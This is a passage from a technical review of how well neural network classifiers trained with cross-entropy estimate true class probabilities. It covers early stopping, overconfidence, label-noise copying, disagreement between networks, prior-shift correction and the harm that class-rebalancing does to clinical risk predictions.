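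In their simulations with 972 examples and 3,888 features, the excess error fell and then rose as training approached interpolation. They proved that, for several kinds of covariance, no classifier has a better worst-case rate than gradient descent stopped at the right time. They stop training when the weight vector is four times as long as a particular optimal weight vector, which is also unknown in practice. The theorem covers only the predicted class. A logistic model could not match this posterior even with unlimited data.

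### Early stopping and weight penalties

Stopping early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ to those that minimise the training loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. For every smooth convex loss, the two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. These limits are loose, but they hold at every stopping time.

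*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the loss itself. Early-stopped weights have a penalised training loss close to the minimum, up to constant factors in the penalty. For logistic regression and similar models with $d$ features and $n$ training examples, the paper's bound on the excess loss is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same as for an explicit penalty.

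With a penalty, the training loss has a finite minimum even on separable data, so training to convergence no longer pushes every output to 0 or 1. But the right size for the penalty depends on the posterior. Take again a single input with a single label, "class 1", and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c^2$ on its logit. The output that minimizes the penalized loss is 0.7 if $\lambda = 0.354$ and 0.9 if $\lambda = 0.046$. The label could occur whether the true probability is 0.7 or 0.9, so the training loss doesn't determine which $\lambda$ is right.

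### Networks with one hidden layer

Ji and colleagues extended the positive result from logistic regression to a simple neural network. It computes

$$f(x) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

and converts $f(x)$ into a probability with the sigmoid function. There are $m$ hidden units. The signs $a_j$ are random and fixed, $\rho$ is a scaling factor, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights $w_j$. The inputs must be bounded, but the posterior can be any function at all.

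They prove that if the sample, the width and the number of steps all grow at suitable rates, the population loss converges to the irreducible loss and the posterior error converges to zero. The growing width removes the need to assume that the network can represent the posterior. Their bound on the excess loss is the sum of three errors. The first comes from approximating the posterior with an infinitely wide reference network with random features, the second from stopping before the training loss is minimal, and the third from the limited sample. The sample error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so simple posteriors that a small reference network can approximate need fewer examples, units and steps.

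This network is far more overparametrised than any in use, but its outputs approach the true class probabilities because training ends before it has fitted the noisy labels. Overparametrisation therefore does not by itself rule out good probabilities.

The theorem describes a limit, and the settings it prescribes aren't practical at ordinary sample sizes. Its rates contain a parameter that can take any value between 0 and 1. If it is one half, 1,000 examples require a hidden layer of $10^{20}$ units and about four steps of gradient descent, each with a very large step size. The weights also stay close to their random starting values during training. Ji and colleagues note that their analysis stops before the network begins to learn features, which is a large part of what networks do in practice.

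They prove a negative result for inputs that consist of a single number. If a rule labels every training example correctly and does not change its prediction between two neighbouring examples with the same label, its excess error on noisy problems stays above a constant, however large the sample. They do not prove that networks need early stopping.

Suppose class 1 has probability 0.7 throughout some interval. About 30% of the labels are "class 0", so both labels are "class 0" in about 9% of neighbouring pairs. Between the two examples in such a pair, the rule has to predict class 0, which is wrong 70% of the time, whereas predicting class 1 would be wrong 30% of the time. This alone raises the error rate in the interval by $0.09 \times 0.4$, or 3.6 percentage points.

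One such rule copies the label of the nearest training example. A majority vote among a number of neighbours that grows like $\ln n$ avoids the problem, but it no longer fits every training label. Ji and colleagues stress that their argument covers only one-dimensional inputs and leaves open what happens in higher dimensions, where some interpolating rules do better.

### When each input has only a few labels

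Probabilities near 0 and 1 can also come from the smallest possible model. Suppose a model has a single parameter, one probability that it outputs for every input, and the true probability is 0.7. Without a penalty, cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the frequency in the training labels. With three labels, the possibilities are:

| Labels in class 1 | Chance of this sample | Fitted output |
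|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2.7% | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 18.9% | 0.33 |
| 2 of 3 | 44.1% | 0.67 |
| 3 of 3 | 34.3% | 1 |

All three labels agree in 37% of samples, and the fitted network then outputs 0 or 1. In 21.6% of samples, it gives the wrong class the higher probability. With ten labels, all agree in only 2.8% of samples, but the output's typical error is still about 0.14. It takes about 100 labels to bring that error below 0.05.

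An output of exactly 0 for a class that can occur has an infinite expected loss, so the expected loss of this fit, averaged over samples, is infinite at any sample size. *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) shows that more general models can have the same problem. In its example, both classes have a probability of one half everywhere, and the model family contains at least one function that assigns class 1 a probability of 0 in one region of the input space and 1 in another. There is a small chance that all the training labels match this function's outputs, and it then has zero training loss but an infinite expected loss.

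Yara and Terada (2024), in *Nonparametric logistic regression with deep learning*, describe an estimator from earlier work that removes the infinity by adding $1/(nK)$ to each of the $K$ outputs and dividing the results by $1 + 1/n$. With $n = 3$ labels and $K = 2$ classes, it changes an output of 1 to 0.875 and an output of 0 to 0.125.

### Overconfidence with more examples than weights

Ordinary logistic regression with many weights and even more examples lies between these extremes. Its training loss has a finite minimum when the examples are numerous and noisy enough. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that its outputs are still too extreme on average.

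They assumed independent Gaussian features and a true logistic model, with the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ growing in a fixed ratio. If $d/n$ is small enough, the fitted model is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense, because among inputs with an output of $p > 0.5$, the true frequency of class 1 is below $p$ by roughly $C_p \cdot d/n$, where $C_p$ is positive for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1.

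Both the length and the direction of the fitted weights $\hat{w}$ contribute. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\hat{w}$ and the true weights $w^*$, the frequency of class 1 among inputs with output $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) \;+\; \sin\theta\,\|w^*\|\,Z\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the logit that produces $p$. Suppose that $w^*$ has length 1, and that $\hat{w}$ is 20% longer and about 26 degrees off. For an output of 0.9, the logit of 2.20 shrinks to 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The random term represents features that the fitted model weights wrongly, and averaging over it lowers the frequency to 0.83.

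Because of the random term, inputs with the same output also have different true probabilities, so the posterior error includes a grouping loss as well as the calibration error from overconfidence of order $d/n$.

In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the model was overconfident at every sample size, and the gap grew as the sample shrank. Bai and colleagues also tested multi-class logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes, with 3,072 features each. The model was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model they had fitted beforehand. Because a logistic model is exactly right for the artificial labels, the overconfidence there cannot come from using the wrong type of model.

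Fitted models are not always overconfident. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for the sigmoid that makes the fitted model slightly underconfident, but only for outputs between 0.5 and 0.51. In classical statistics, where $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. Bai and colleagues also report that a penalty on the weights generally reduces the calibration error, although the best penalty for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

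### How many examples a deep network needs

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber asked how fast the outputs of a deep network approach the posterior as the sample grows. They studied networks with many layers, softmax outputs and mostly zero weights, and assumed that the posterior is smooth. In their notation $\beta$ measures smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that the posterior has, and $d$ is the number of input features. The index $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely the true probabilities are close to zero, and $\alpha = 0$ makes no assumption about this. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the expected KL divergence, truncated to keep it finite, shrinks like

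$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, halving the bound requires the following increase in the number of examples:

| Input features $d$ | Probabilities rarely near zero ($\alpha = 1$) | No assumption ($\alpha = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 20 | 64 times | about 2,000 times |
| 100 | 67 million times | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times |

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input features, so smoothness alone guarantees almost nothing for images. Yara and Terada prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case without further assumptions ($\alpha = 0$).

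The rate improves if the posterior has a simpler structure. If each class's logit is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, Yara and Terada obtain a rate of $n^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}$ for the squared Hellinger distance, which measures the gap between two lists of probabilities and is always finite. With $\beta = 2$, halving the error bound takes about 2.8 times as many examples, whatever the number of features. Real images plausibly have some helpful structure, but nobody knows the posterior well enough to check which rate applies.

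Unlike the early-stopping theorems, these results assume that training comes close to the lowest training loss the network can reach. This does not harm the probability estimates because the networks are small relative to the sample. In Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, the number of non-zero weights grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the network is not overparametrised. Yara and Terada allow all the weights to be non-zero, but their layers are only about as wide as the square root of that number. Neither theorem covers a network that has enough weights to fit every noisy label and is trained until it does.

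Learning probabilities can also take more data than learning to classify. Classification is easiest when the true class probabilities are far from one half, but Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's convergence rate for estimating those probabilities is slowest when many of them are close to zero.

*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers (2025)* compares cross-entropy with the hinge loss, which is lowest when the output is +1 or −1, whichever labels the more probable class. Under the paper's assumptions, networks trained with the hinge loss reach the best possible convergence rate for classification error, up to logarithmic factors, while the rate for cross-entropy is slower. The paper attributes the slower rate to cross-entropy training capturing more about the exact class probabilities than classification requires. Hinge loss training avoids this slowdown, but the network's outputs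 do not estimate the class probabilities.

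## When the predicted class is right but the probability is wrong

A network trained with cross-entropy can also match the Bayes classifier when its probabilities are wrong. With two classes, its predicted probability of class 1 only has to be on the same side of one half as the true probability $\eta(x)$. The Bayes decision boundary is the set of inputs where $\eta(x)$ crosses one half.

### What a wrong decision costs

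Choosing the less probable class at an input raises the error rate there by $|2\eta - 1|$, as derived earlier. Averaging over all inputs gives the excess error exactly:

$$\text{excess error} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,|2\eta(x) - 1| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{network and Bayes classifier disagree at } x\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 where the two disagree and 0 elsewhere. The network's output affects the formula only through its side of one half. Suppose that $\eta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the Bayes error is 25%:

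| Network's output | Root-mean-square posterior error | Inputs where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| $\eta + 0.05$, capped at 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 25.25% |
| $\eta + 0.1$, capped at 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.99 if $\eta > 0.5$, otherwise 0.01 | 0.28 | 0% | 25% |

The network in the last row has the worst probabilities but makes no avoidable mistakes. A shift of 0.1 changes the decision only where $\eta$ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and a wrong decision there raises the probability of error by 0.1 on average. Halving the shift halves both the number of wrong decisions and the average increase in error from each one, so the excess error falls to a quarter.

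The excess error falls even faster if few inputs have a posterior near one half. A Tsybakov noise condition limits the share of such inputs. The convergence theorem for hinge-loss networks in the previous section assumes this condition, and the convergence rate improves as the limit gets stricter.

With more than two classes, predicting a class other than the most probable one raises the probability of error at an input by the largest true probability minus that of the predicted class. Predicting "melanoma" for the 70/20/10 lesion adds 0.5, but it would add only 0.01 if the true probabilities were 40/39/21.

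Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, use the relation in the other direction, to bound how often a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier. If the true probability of the most probable class exceeds that of every other class by at least $\gamma$ at every input, the share of inputs where the two disagree is at most (excess error)/$\gamma$. With a lead of 0.4, an excess error of one percentage point allows disagreement on at most 2.5% of inputs. Without such a lead, a classifier can have almost no excess error and still disagree often.

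### The mislabelled cats

Training a large network until it fits every label can move its decision boundary away from the Bayes boundary. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed this in *Distributional Generalization* with CIFAR-10 photographs. They relabelled all 50,000 training images as "animal" or "object", then gave each cat the label "object" with probability 30%. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so 3% of all labels were wrong. Under this labelling, the posterior for a cat is 70% "animal" and 30% "object", so the Bayes classifier classifies every cat as an animal.

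They trained a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, to zero training error. On new photographs, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and classified the other animals largely as before. The errors were concentrated among cats even though few training labels were wrong and no label told the network which animals were cats.

The predictions for cats therefore resemble random draws from the posterior. Such a draw has a higher error rate than the Bayes classifier. At an input with $\eta = 0.7$, the Bayes classifier is wrong 30% of the time. A draw picks the more probable class 70% of the time and is then wrong with probability 0.3. It picks the other class 30% of the time and is then wrong with probability 0.7:

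$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

The excess-error formula gives the same result. The draw disagrees with the Bayes classifier 30% of the time, and each disagreement raises the probability of error by 0.4, which adds 0.12 to the error rate. For any $\eta$ above one half, the extra error is $(1-\eta)(2\eta-1)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.125 at $\eta = 0.75$. A draw never has more than twice the Bayes error.

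In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled images of one CIFAR-10 class as another with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. For images of the original class, the Bayes classifier would never predict the new label when this probability was below one half and would always predict it above one half. The network instead predicted the new label on test images at close to the training rate across the whole range.

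These experiments used only the predicted labels, so they do not measure the posterior error of the softmax outputs. If a network's outputs are also close to 0 or 1, as the growth of the weights on separable data suggests, its squared error for a cat would average $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. A network that always gave "animal" a probability of 0.99 would have a squared error of 0.084 and also make the right decision.

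Nakkiran and Bansal also saw label noise copied by decision trees and support vector machines, which they did not train with a proper loss, so the copying is not specific to cross-entropy. It requires a model that can tell the affected group apart and that fits the wrong labels. A fully connected network, which confuses cats with dogs even when trained on correct labels, did not reproduce the result. Neither did a WideResNet stopped early, because it had not fitted the wrong training labels.

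### Two conjectures

Nakkiran and Bansal proposed a general rule called feature calibration. A division of the inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes, is distinguishable if the same kind of model, trained on the same number of examples labelled by group, would identify the group of a new input with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. For any distinguishable division, they conjecture that an interpolating classifier trained on the original task predicts each class within each group about as often as that class occurs there. More precisely, the joint distribution of group and predicted class is within $\varepsilon$ of the joint distribution of group and true label in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event).

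The pattern also appears without label noise. AlexNet, an early image network, is only 56.5% accurate on ImageNet, but it distinguishes dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, but it is wrong about whether a dog is a terrier about 9% of the time. The predicted frequency of a class within a group can be correct even when predictions for individual inputs are wrong, and the same is true of calibrated outputs.

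They proved the conjecture for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. The proof assumes that the nearest neighbour of a random test input is distributed like a random input, so the neighbour's group and label occur together with the right frequencies. Because the division is distinguishable, the neighbour nearly always belongs to the same group as the test input, so the copied label has the right frequencies within that group.

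The agreement conjecture is that two classifiers of the same type, trained on separate samples from the same distribution, agree with each other on new inputs about as often as each agrees with the true label. This would follow if their predictions were independent draws from the posterior. At $\eta = 0.7$, for example, two draws agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and a draw matches a fresh label with the same probability.

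Nakkiran and Bansal confirmed the equality on average for image networks, kernel methods and decision trees, but it failed for individual inputs, so independent draws from the posterior at every input can't be the full explanation. They also left open exactly which distributions and classifiers the conjectures cover.

### Recovering probabilities from many networks

If each network's prediction were an independent draw from the posterior, the share of networks that predict a class would estimate its true probability. Nakkiran and Bansal reported preliminary support for this when they trained many networks on separate samples. At a true probability of 0.7, it takes about 100 networks to bring the typical error below 0.05, just as it takes about 100 labels. Identifying the more probable class takes fewer, since a majority vote of 15 networks is right 95% of the time.

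Kaplun and colleagues formalized the idea by calling a training method a sampler if, given enough data, the joint distribution of inputs and predicted labels approaches that of inputs and real labels. A sampler disagrees with the Bayes classifier at a rate equal to the noise rate of the labels, while the majority vote of enough samplers approaches the Bayes classifier. Single ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong averaged 81.3% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set, and a majority vote of ten networks reached 87.8%. A new network trained on millions of similar images labelled by the ten reached about 90%.

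Kaplun and colleagues proved that the nearest-neighbour method is a sampler if the posterior changes gradually with the input. They also proved this for a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, when the input is a single number and the network fits every label with the smallest possible weights. This network joins the training labels, coded as +1 and −1, with straight lines. Between a +1 and a −1 the line crosses zero halfway, so the prediction is again the label of the nearest training example. Without the restriction on the weights, a network could fit each wrong label with a narrow spike and be right almost everywhere else. They left inputs with more than one feature for future work.

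Two networks trained on the same data can also disagree with each other about as often as they are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same examples, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which the two networks disagreed, so one can estimate accuracy by measuring disagreement on unlabelled data.

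Jiang and colleagues proved that, on average, two training runs disagree as often as one run is wrong if the runs' vote shares are calibrated. Suppose a share $q_k$ of all possible training runs predicts class $k$ at some input, where the true probability of class $k$ is $\eta_k$. Two runs disagree there with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$, and one run is wrong with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k \eta_k$. Calibration means that $\eta_k$ averages $q$ over all the cases where a class gets a share $q$, so the two probabilities have the same average. They found the shares to be well calibrated in practice but did not prove why.

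Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the theorem follows almost immediately from this definition of calibration and applies to any model that outputs probabilities. They also pointed out that checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. With 25 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, they found that calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs from a different source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which calibration does not explain. Averaging the networks' softmax outputs gave better calibration than counting their votes.

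### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

More data might be expected to remove the copied noise. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify training methods by what happens to the error rate as the number of examples grows without limit and the problem stays fixed:

| Type | Limit of the error rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The Bayes error | Networks stopped early; a vote among a slowly growing number of nearest neighbours |
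| Tempered | Above the Bayes error but better than random guessing | Interpolating networks; 1-nearest-neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Random guessing | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty |

To place deep networks in this scheme, Mallinar and colleagues trained WideResNets on photographs of animals and vehicles, with some labels randomly flipped, until the networks fit every training label. As the training set grew, the error on correctly labelled test images settled above zero, at a level that depended on the flip rate. In their classification experiments, the plots of test error against flip rate approached lines with slope one, so flipping another 10% of the labels added about ten percentage points of error. A sampler would behave the same way, but they knew of no theoretical explanation for the slope. Their datasets were at most moderate in size.

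When training was stopped early at the best moment, by contrast, the test error of WideResNets on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero as the sample grew, even with many wrong labels. In a synthetic regression problem, the test error fell to nearly its lowest possible value early in training, then rose once the training error dropped below the noise level.

Interpolation doesn't always copy noise in full. For kernel regression without a penalty, Mallinar and colleagues derived the limiting test error from the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how readily the method fits patterns of increasing complexity. If the $i$-th eigenvalue shrinks like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, compared with a minimum possible error of $\sigma^2$. For the Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha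 = 1 + 1/d$, so with $d = 10$ the limiting error is only 10% above the minimum. The derivation uses an approximation from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

Later theory covers networks more directly. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) considers labels that are generated by a "teacher" network and then flipped at random. It proves tempered overfitting for the smallest networks that fit all the labels and for networks drawn at random from those that fit them. In regression, *Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the error of interpolating networks when an adversary changes a fraction of the labels by a limited amount. The bound contains a term proportional to that fraction, which more data does not remove. Since this is an upper bound, it does not prove that the error itself persists.

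*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) explains why stopping early helps in a two-layer convolutional network. In its model, each input contains a signal that depends on the label and noise that doesn't. The network first learns the signal and fits all correctly labelled examples while ignoring the mislabelled ones. Later, the gradient along the noise becomes larger than the gradient along the signal. The network then uses the noise to memorise the mislabelled examples, and its accuracy on new data falls.

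### What the boundaries look like

*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) plots the predicted class across flat slices of the input space, each passing through three photographs. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starting weights each had a test accuracy of about 95%, but they predicted the same class at only about 84% of the points on these slices. The points between photographs are blends that do not occur in the data, so cross-entropy training hardly constrains the predictions there.

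Somepalli and colleagues then trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Very narrow networks could not fit the wrong labels and had smooth boundaries. When the networks were just wide enough to fit the wrong labels, the slices broke up into many small regions that changed from run to run, and the test error peaked. In much wider networks, the boundaries became smooth and reproducible again, and the test error fell.

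The wide networks still fitted the wrong labels. At the critical width, a mislabelled car lay almost on the boundary of the region that carried its wrong label, but in a wide network it lay near the middle. Mislabelled images also lay farther from the edges of their regions, measured in random directions, as width increased. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the peak in test error comes mainly from unstable boundaries, not from the regions around wrong labels. The networks also became more confident as they grew wider.

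*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) found a similar link between instability and error over the course of training. Among 20 small ResNets trained for 500 epochs on data with 20% wrong labels, the differences between the networks' decision boundaries rose and fell with the test error. This variation can't be seen in a single trained network, but comparing the predictions of several can reveal it without any labels.

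## Class imbalance and changed class frequencies

Class imbalance can make a network's predicted classes look useless even when its probabilities are right. Imbalance has two separate effects. It shifts the true class probabilities through Bayes' rule, even with unlimited data, and it leaves the network with few examples of the rare classes.

### A low probability for a rare class can be correct

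Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test result is 20 times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. The odds of disease after such a result are $20 \times 1/99$, a probability of about 17%. A network that outputs 0.17 is correct, but the Bayes classifier still predicts "healthy". It would predict "ill" only for a result at least 99 times as common among the ill, and the input may not contain evidence that strong.

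van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated this situation with logistic regression. When 1% of patients had the event and the cutoff was 0.5, the typical model identified none of them. Its accuracy was about 99%, and its average predicted risk was close to the true frequency. The fault lay in the cutoff, which should depend on the costs of the two kinds of mistake and which a user can change without retraining.

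With unlimited data, cross-entropy leads to the posterior even if the classes are imbalanced. The outputs can be wrong, however, when the class frequencies in use differ from those in training.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

In many medical studies, researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A network trained on their data returns the posterior for a population in which half the people are ill. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for a population with a different proportion of ill people.

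Write $\pi_i$ for the frequency of class $i$ in training and $\pi'_i$ for its frequency in use. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an input $x$ within a class in two ways:

$$P(x \mid i) = \frac{P(i \mid x)\,P(x)}{\pi_i} = \frac{P'(i \mid x)\,P'(x)}{\pi'_i}$$

The two are equal because only the class frequencies have changed, which is the definition of prior shift. Solving for the new posterior leaves a factor $P(x)/P'(x)$ that is the same for every class, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes it:

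$$P'(i \mid x) = \frac{(\pi'_i/\pi_i)\,P(i \mid x)}{\sum_j (\pi'_j/\pi_j)\,P(j \mid x)}$$

If a network trained on balanced data outputs 0.9 for a class that makes up 1% of cases in use, that class gets $0.9 \times 0.01/0.5 = 0.018$ and the other gets $0.1 \times 0.99/0.5 = 0.198$. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of the rare class is $0.018/0.216 = 0.083$.

The predicted class can change as well. Suppose 80% of the skin clinic's patients have moles, 5% have melanomas and 15% have keratoses, and the ambiguous lesion has its usual posterior of 70% mole, 20% melanoma and 10% keratosis. At a referral hospital where the proportions are 65%, 20% and 15%, the posterior for the same photograph is about 39% mole, 54% melanoma and 7% keratosis. Each posterior is correct for the patients at its own site.

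With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds of every input by the same number, so it never changes which of two inputs is riskier. Dividing the odds by the ratio of the training frequencies gives the ratio of the two likelihoods, which, as Duarte and colleagues note, doesn't depend on how common the classes are. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, show that this ratio can be recovered even from classifiers that return only a class, given a family of them that are each the best possible for a different class frequency. If the predicted class for an input flips when class 1 makes up 10% of the population, the input is nine times as probable under class 1 as under class 0. Their analysis assumes unlimited data.

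The correction assumes that the network's output is the posterior for the training data, and it can magnify errors in that output. Suppose the right output on balanced data is 0.9 but an overconfident network gives 0.999. The corrected probability for the 1% class is then 0.91 instead of 0.083, so an error of about 0.1 grows to more than 0.8.

Reweighting by class frequency also assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If the referral hospital sees more advanced melanomas or uses a different camera, reweighting won't give the hospital's posterior. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Loss Curve* that, for image classifiers, a change in frequencies alone matters little for decisions when nearly every input has an obvious class.

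### When the new frequencies are unknown

A hospital may not know how common a disease is among its patients. Saerens and colleagues estimate such class frequencies from unlabelled data with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which corrects every output using the current guess of the frequencies, takes the average corrected output as the next guess, and repeats.

Suppose a network trained on balanced data gives one kind of patient a risk of 0.9 and another kind 0.1. In a new population where 20% are ill, 26% of patients are of the first kind. The network's average output is then 0.308, which is higher than the true rate of 0.2. Correcting the outputs for an illness rate of 0.308 and averaging again gives 0.243. Repeating this gives 0.219, then 0.208, and the estimates converge to 0.2.

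Saerens and colleagues tested the method on small networks trained on equal numbers from two classes. Ringnorm is an artificial dataset with 20 features, and the other three are medical. The table gives percentages:

| Test data | True frequency in use | Estimated frequency | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, estimated frequencies | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 10 | 14.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
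| Ringnorm | 50 | 49.2 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 24.8 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 18.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 20 | 24.6 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The gains in accuracy were largest where the uncorrected network did worst. The estimated class frequencies were usually pulled towards 50%, the frequency in the training data. On Ringnorm, where the true posterior is known, reducing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100 raised the average distance between output and posterior from about 0.11 to 0.20. The estimate of a class frequency whose true value was 20% rose only from 22.0% to 24.9%, so the method can still be used to count classes or choose between them when the outputs are poor. These accuracies don't show that the corrected probabilities were right for individual patients.

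### What class weights and resampling do

Developers often rebalance the training data on purpose, hoping to make a network take a rare class seriously. One way is to multiply the loss on each rare example by a weight $w$. If $\eta$ is the true probability of the rare class at some input, the expected loss becomes

$$-w\,\eta \log p - (1-\eta)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

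Weighting the rare class's loss by $w$ multiplies that class's odds in the best output by $w$. A true probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, so with $w = 9$ the best output is 0.5. Repeating each rare example $w$ times has the same effect on the expected loss. Keeping a random fraction $1/w$ of the common examples does too, but it discards data.

When $w$ is the ratio of common to rare examples, the best output is the posterior for a balanced population. This is the same correction used for prior shift, but here the class frequencies have not changed. If $w$ is known, dividing the rare class's odds by $w$ reverses the correction.

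The formula describes the minimum of the population loss, but loss weights may have little effect on a network that fits every training label. When an example's margin $m$ (its logit in favour of the correct label) is large, its loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(m - \log w)}$, which is the same as lowering the margin by $\log w$, or about 2.2 for a weight of 9. On separable data the margins grow without limit during training, so this fixed shift matters less and less.

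### Harm to clinical risk predictions

van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared logistic regressions trained on the original data with ones trained after three kinds of resampling. Random undersampling discards patients without the event, and random oversampling repeats patients with it. SMOTE invents patients with the event by interpolating between real ones. In each case the two classes ended up equally large.

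They measured the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to the log-odds of a model's predictions to make them right on average. A negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. If resampling does nothing except multiply the odds by $w$, the intercept should be $-\log w$, which can be calculated from the event frequency alone:

| Data | Patients with the event | $-\log w$ | Intercept after resampling |
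|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulations | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulations | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |

The simulated figures are medians over 2,000 runs per scenario. Without resampling, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03.

The ovarian data came from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour that surgeons had removed and tested. Resampling didn't change how well the models ranked patients. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random patient with cancer gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. Resampling raised the share of cancers detected at a cutoff of 0.5 from about 30% to around 70%, but lowering the cutoff to 0.192, the frequency of cancer in the training set, did the same without resampling.

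Multiplying the odds by 4.2 turns a true risk of 9% into a predicted 30%, so a doctor who uses these predictions to refer women with a risk above 30% would refer many whose true risk is below 10%. When false alarms were weighed against detected cancers at the rate the cutoff implies, the resampled models did more harm than referring nobody at cutoffs of 0.3 and above.

In the simulations, refitting only the constant term on the original data removed most of the bias. It couldn't correct the overly spread-out predicted risks that oversampling and especially SMOTE produced. It also couldn't help when undersampling left some models with only 25 patients per class and 24 predictors, where the classes became separable and the ordinary fit failed to converge.

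Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, and included boosted trees, random forests and a neural network. Event frequencies ranged from under 2% for hypoglycaemia in intensive care to 35% for diabetes. No form of resampling improved the ranking of patients. The area under the curve fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.01 with SMOTE and 0.004 with undersampling, though the drop with undersampling was not statistically significant. The mean squared error of the predicted risks rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. For an event with a frequency of 5%, predicting 5% for everyone gives a mean squared error of only 0.0475, so a model trained on resampled data can have a larger error than this constant prediction.

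Andersen and colleagues report that the simulations in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero et al., 2025) gave similar results across several algorithms, and that standard recalibration didn't fully undo the damage. SMOTE in particular alters the distribution of patients within the rare class, so dividing the odds by $w$ no longer exactly reverses its effect.

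### Logit adjustment

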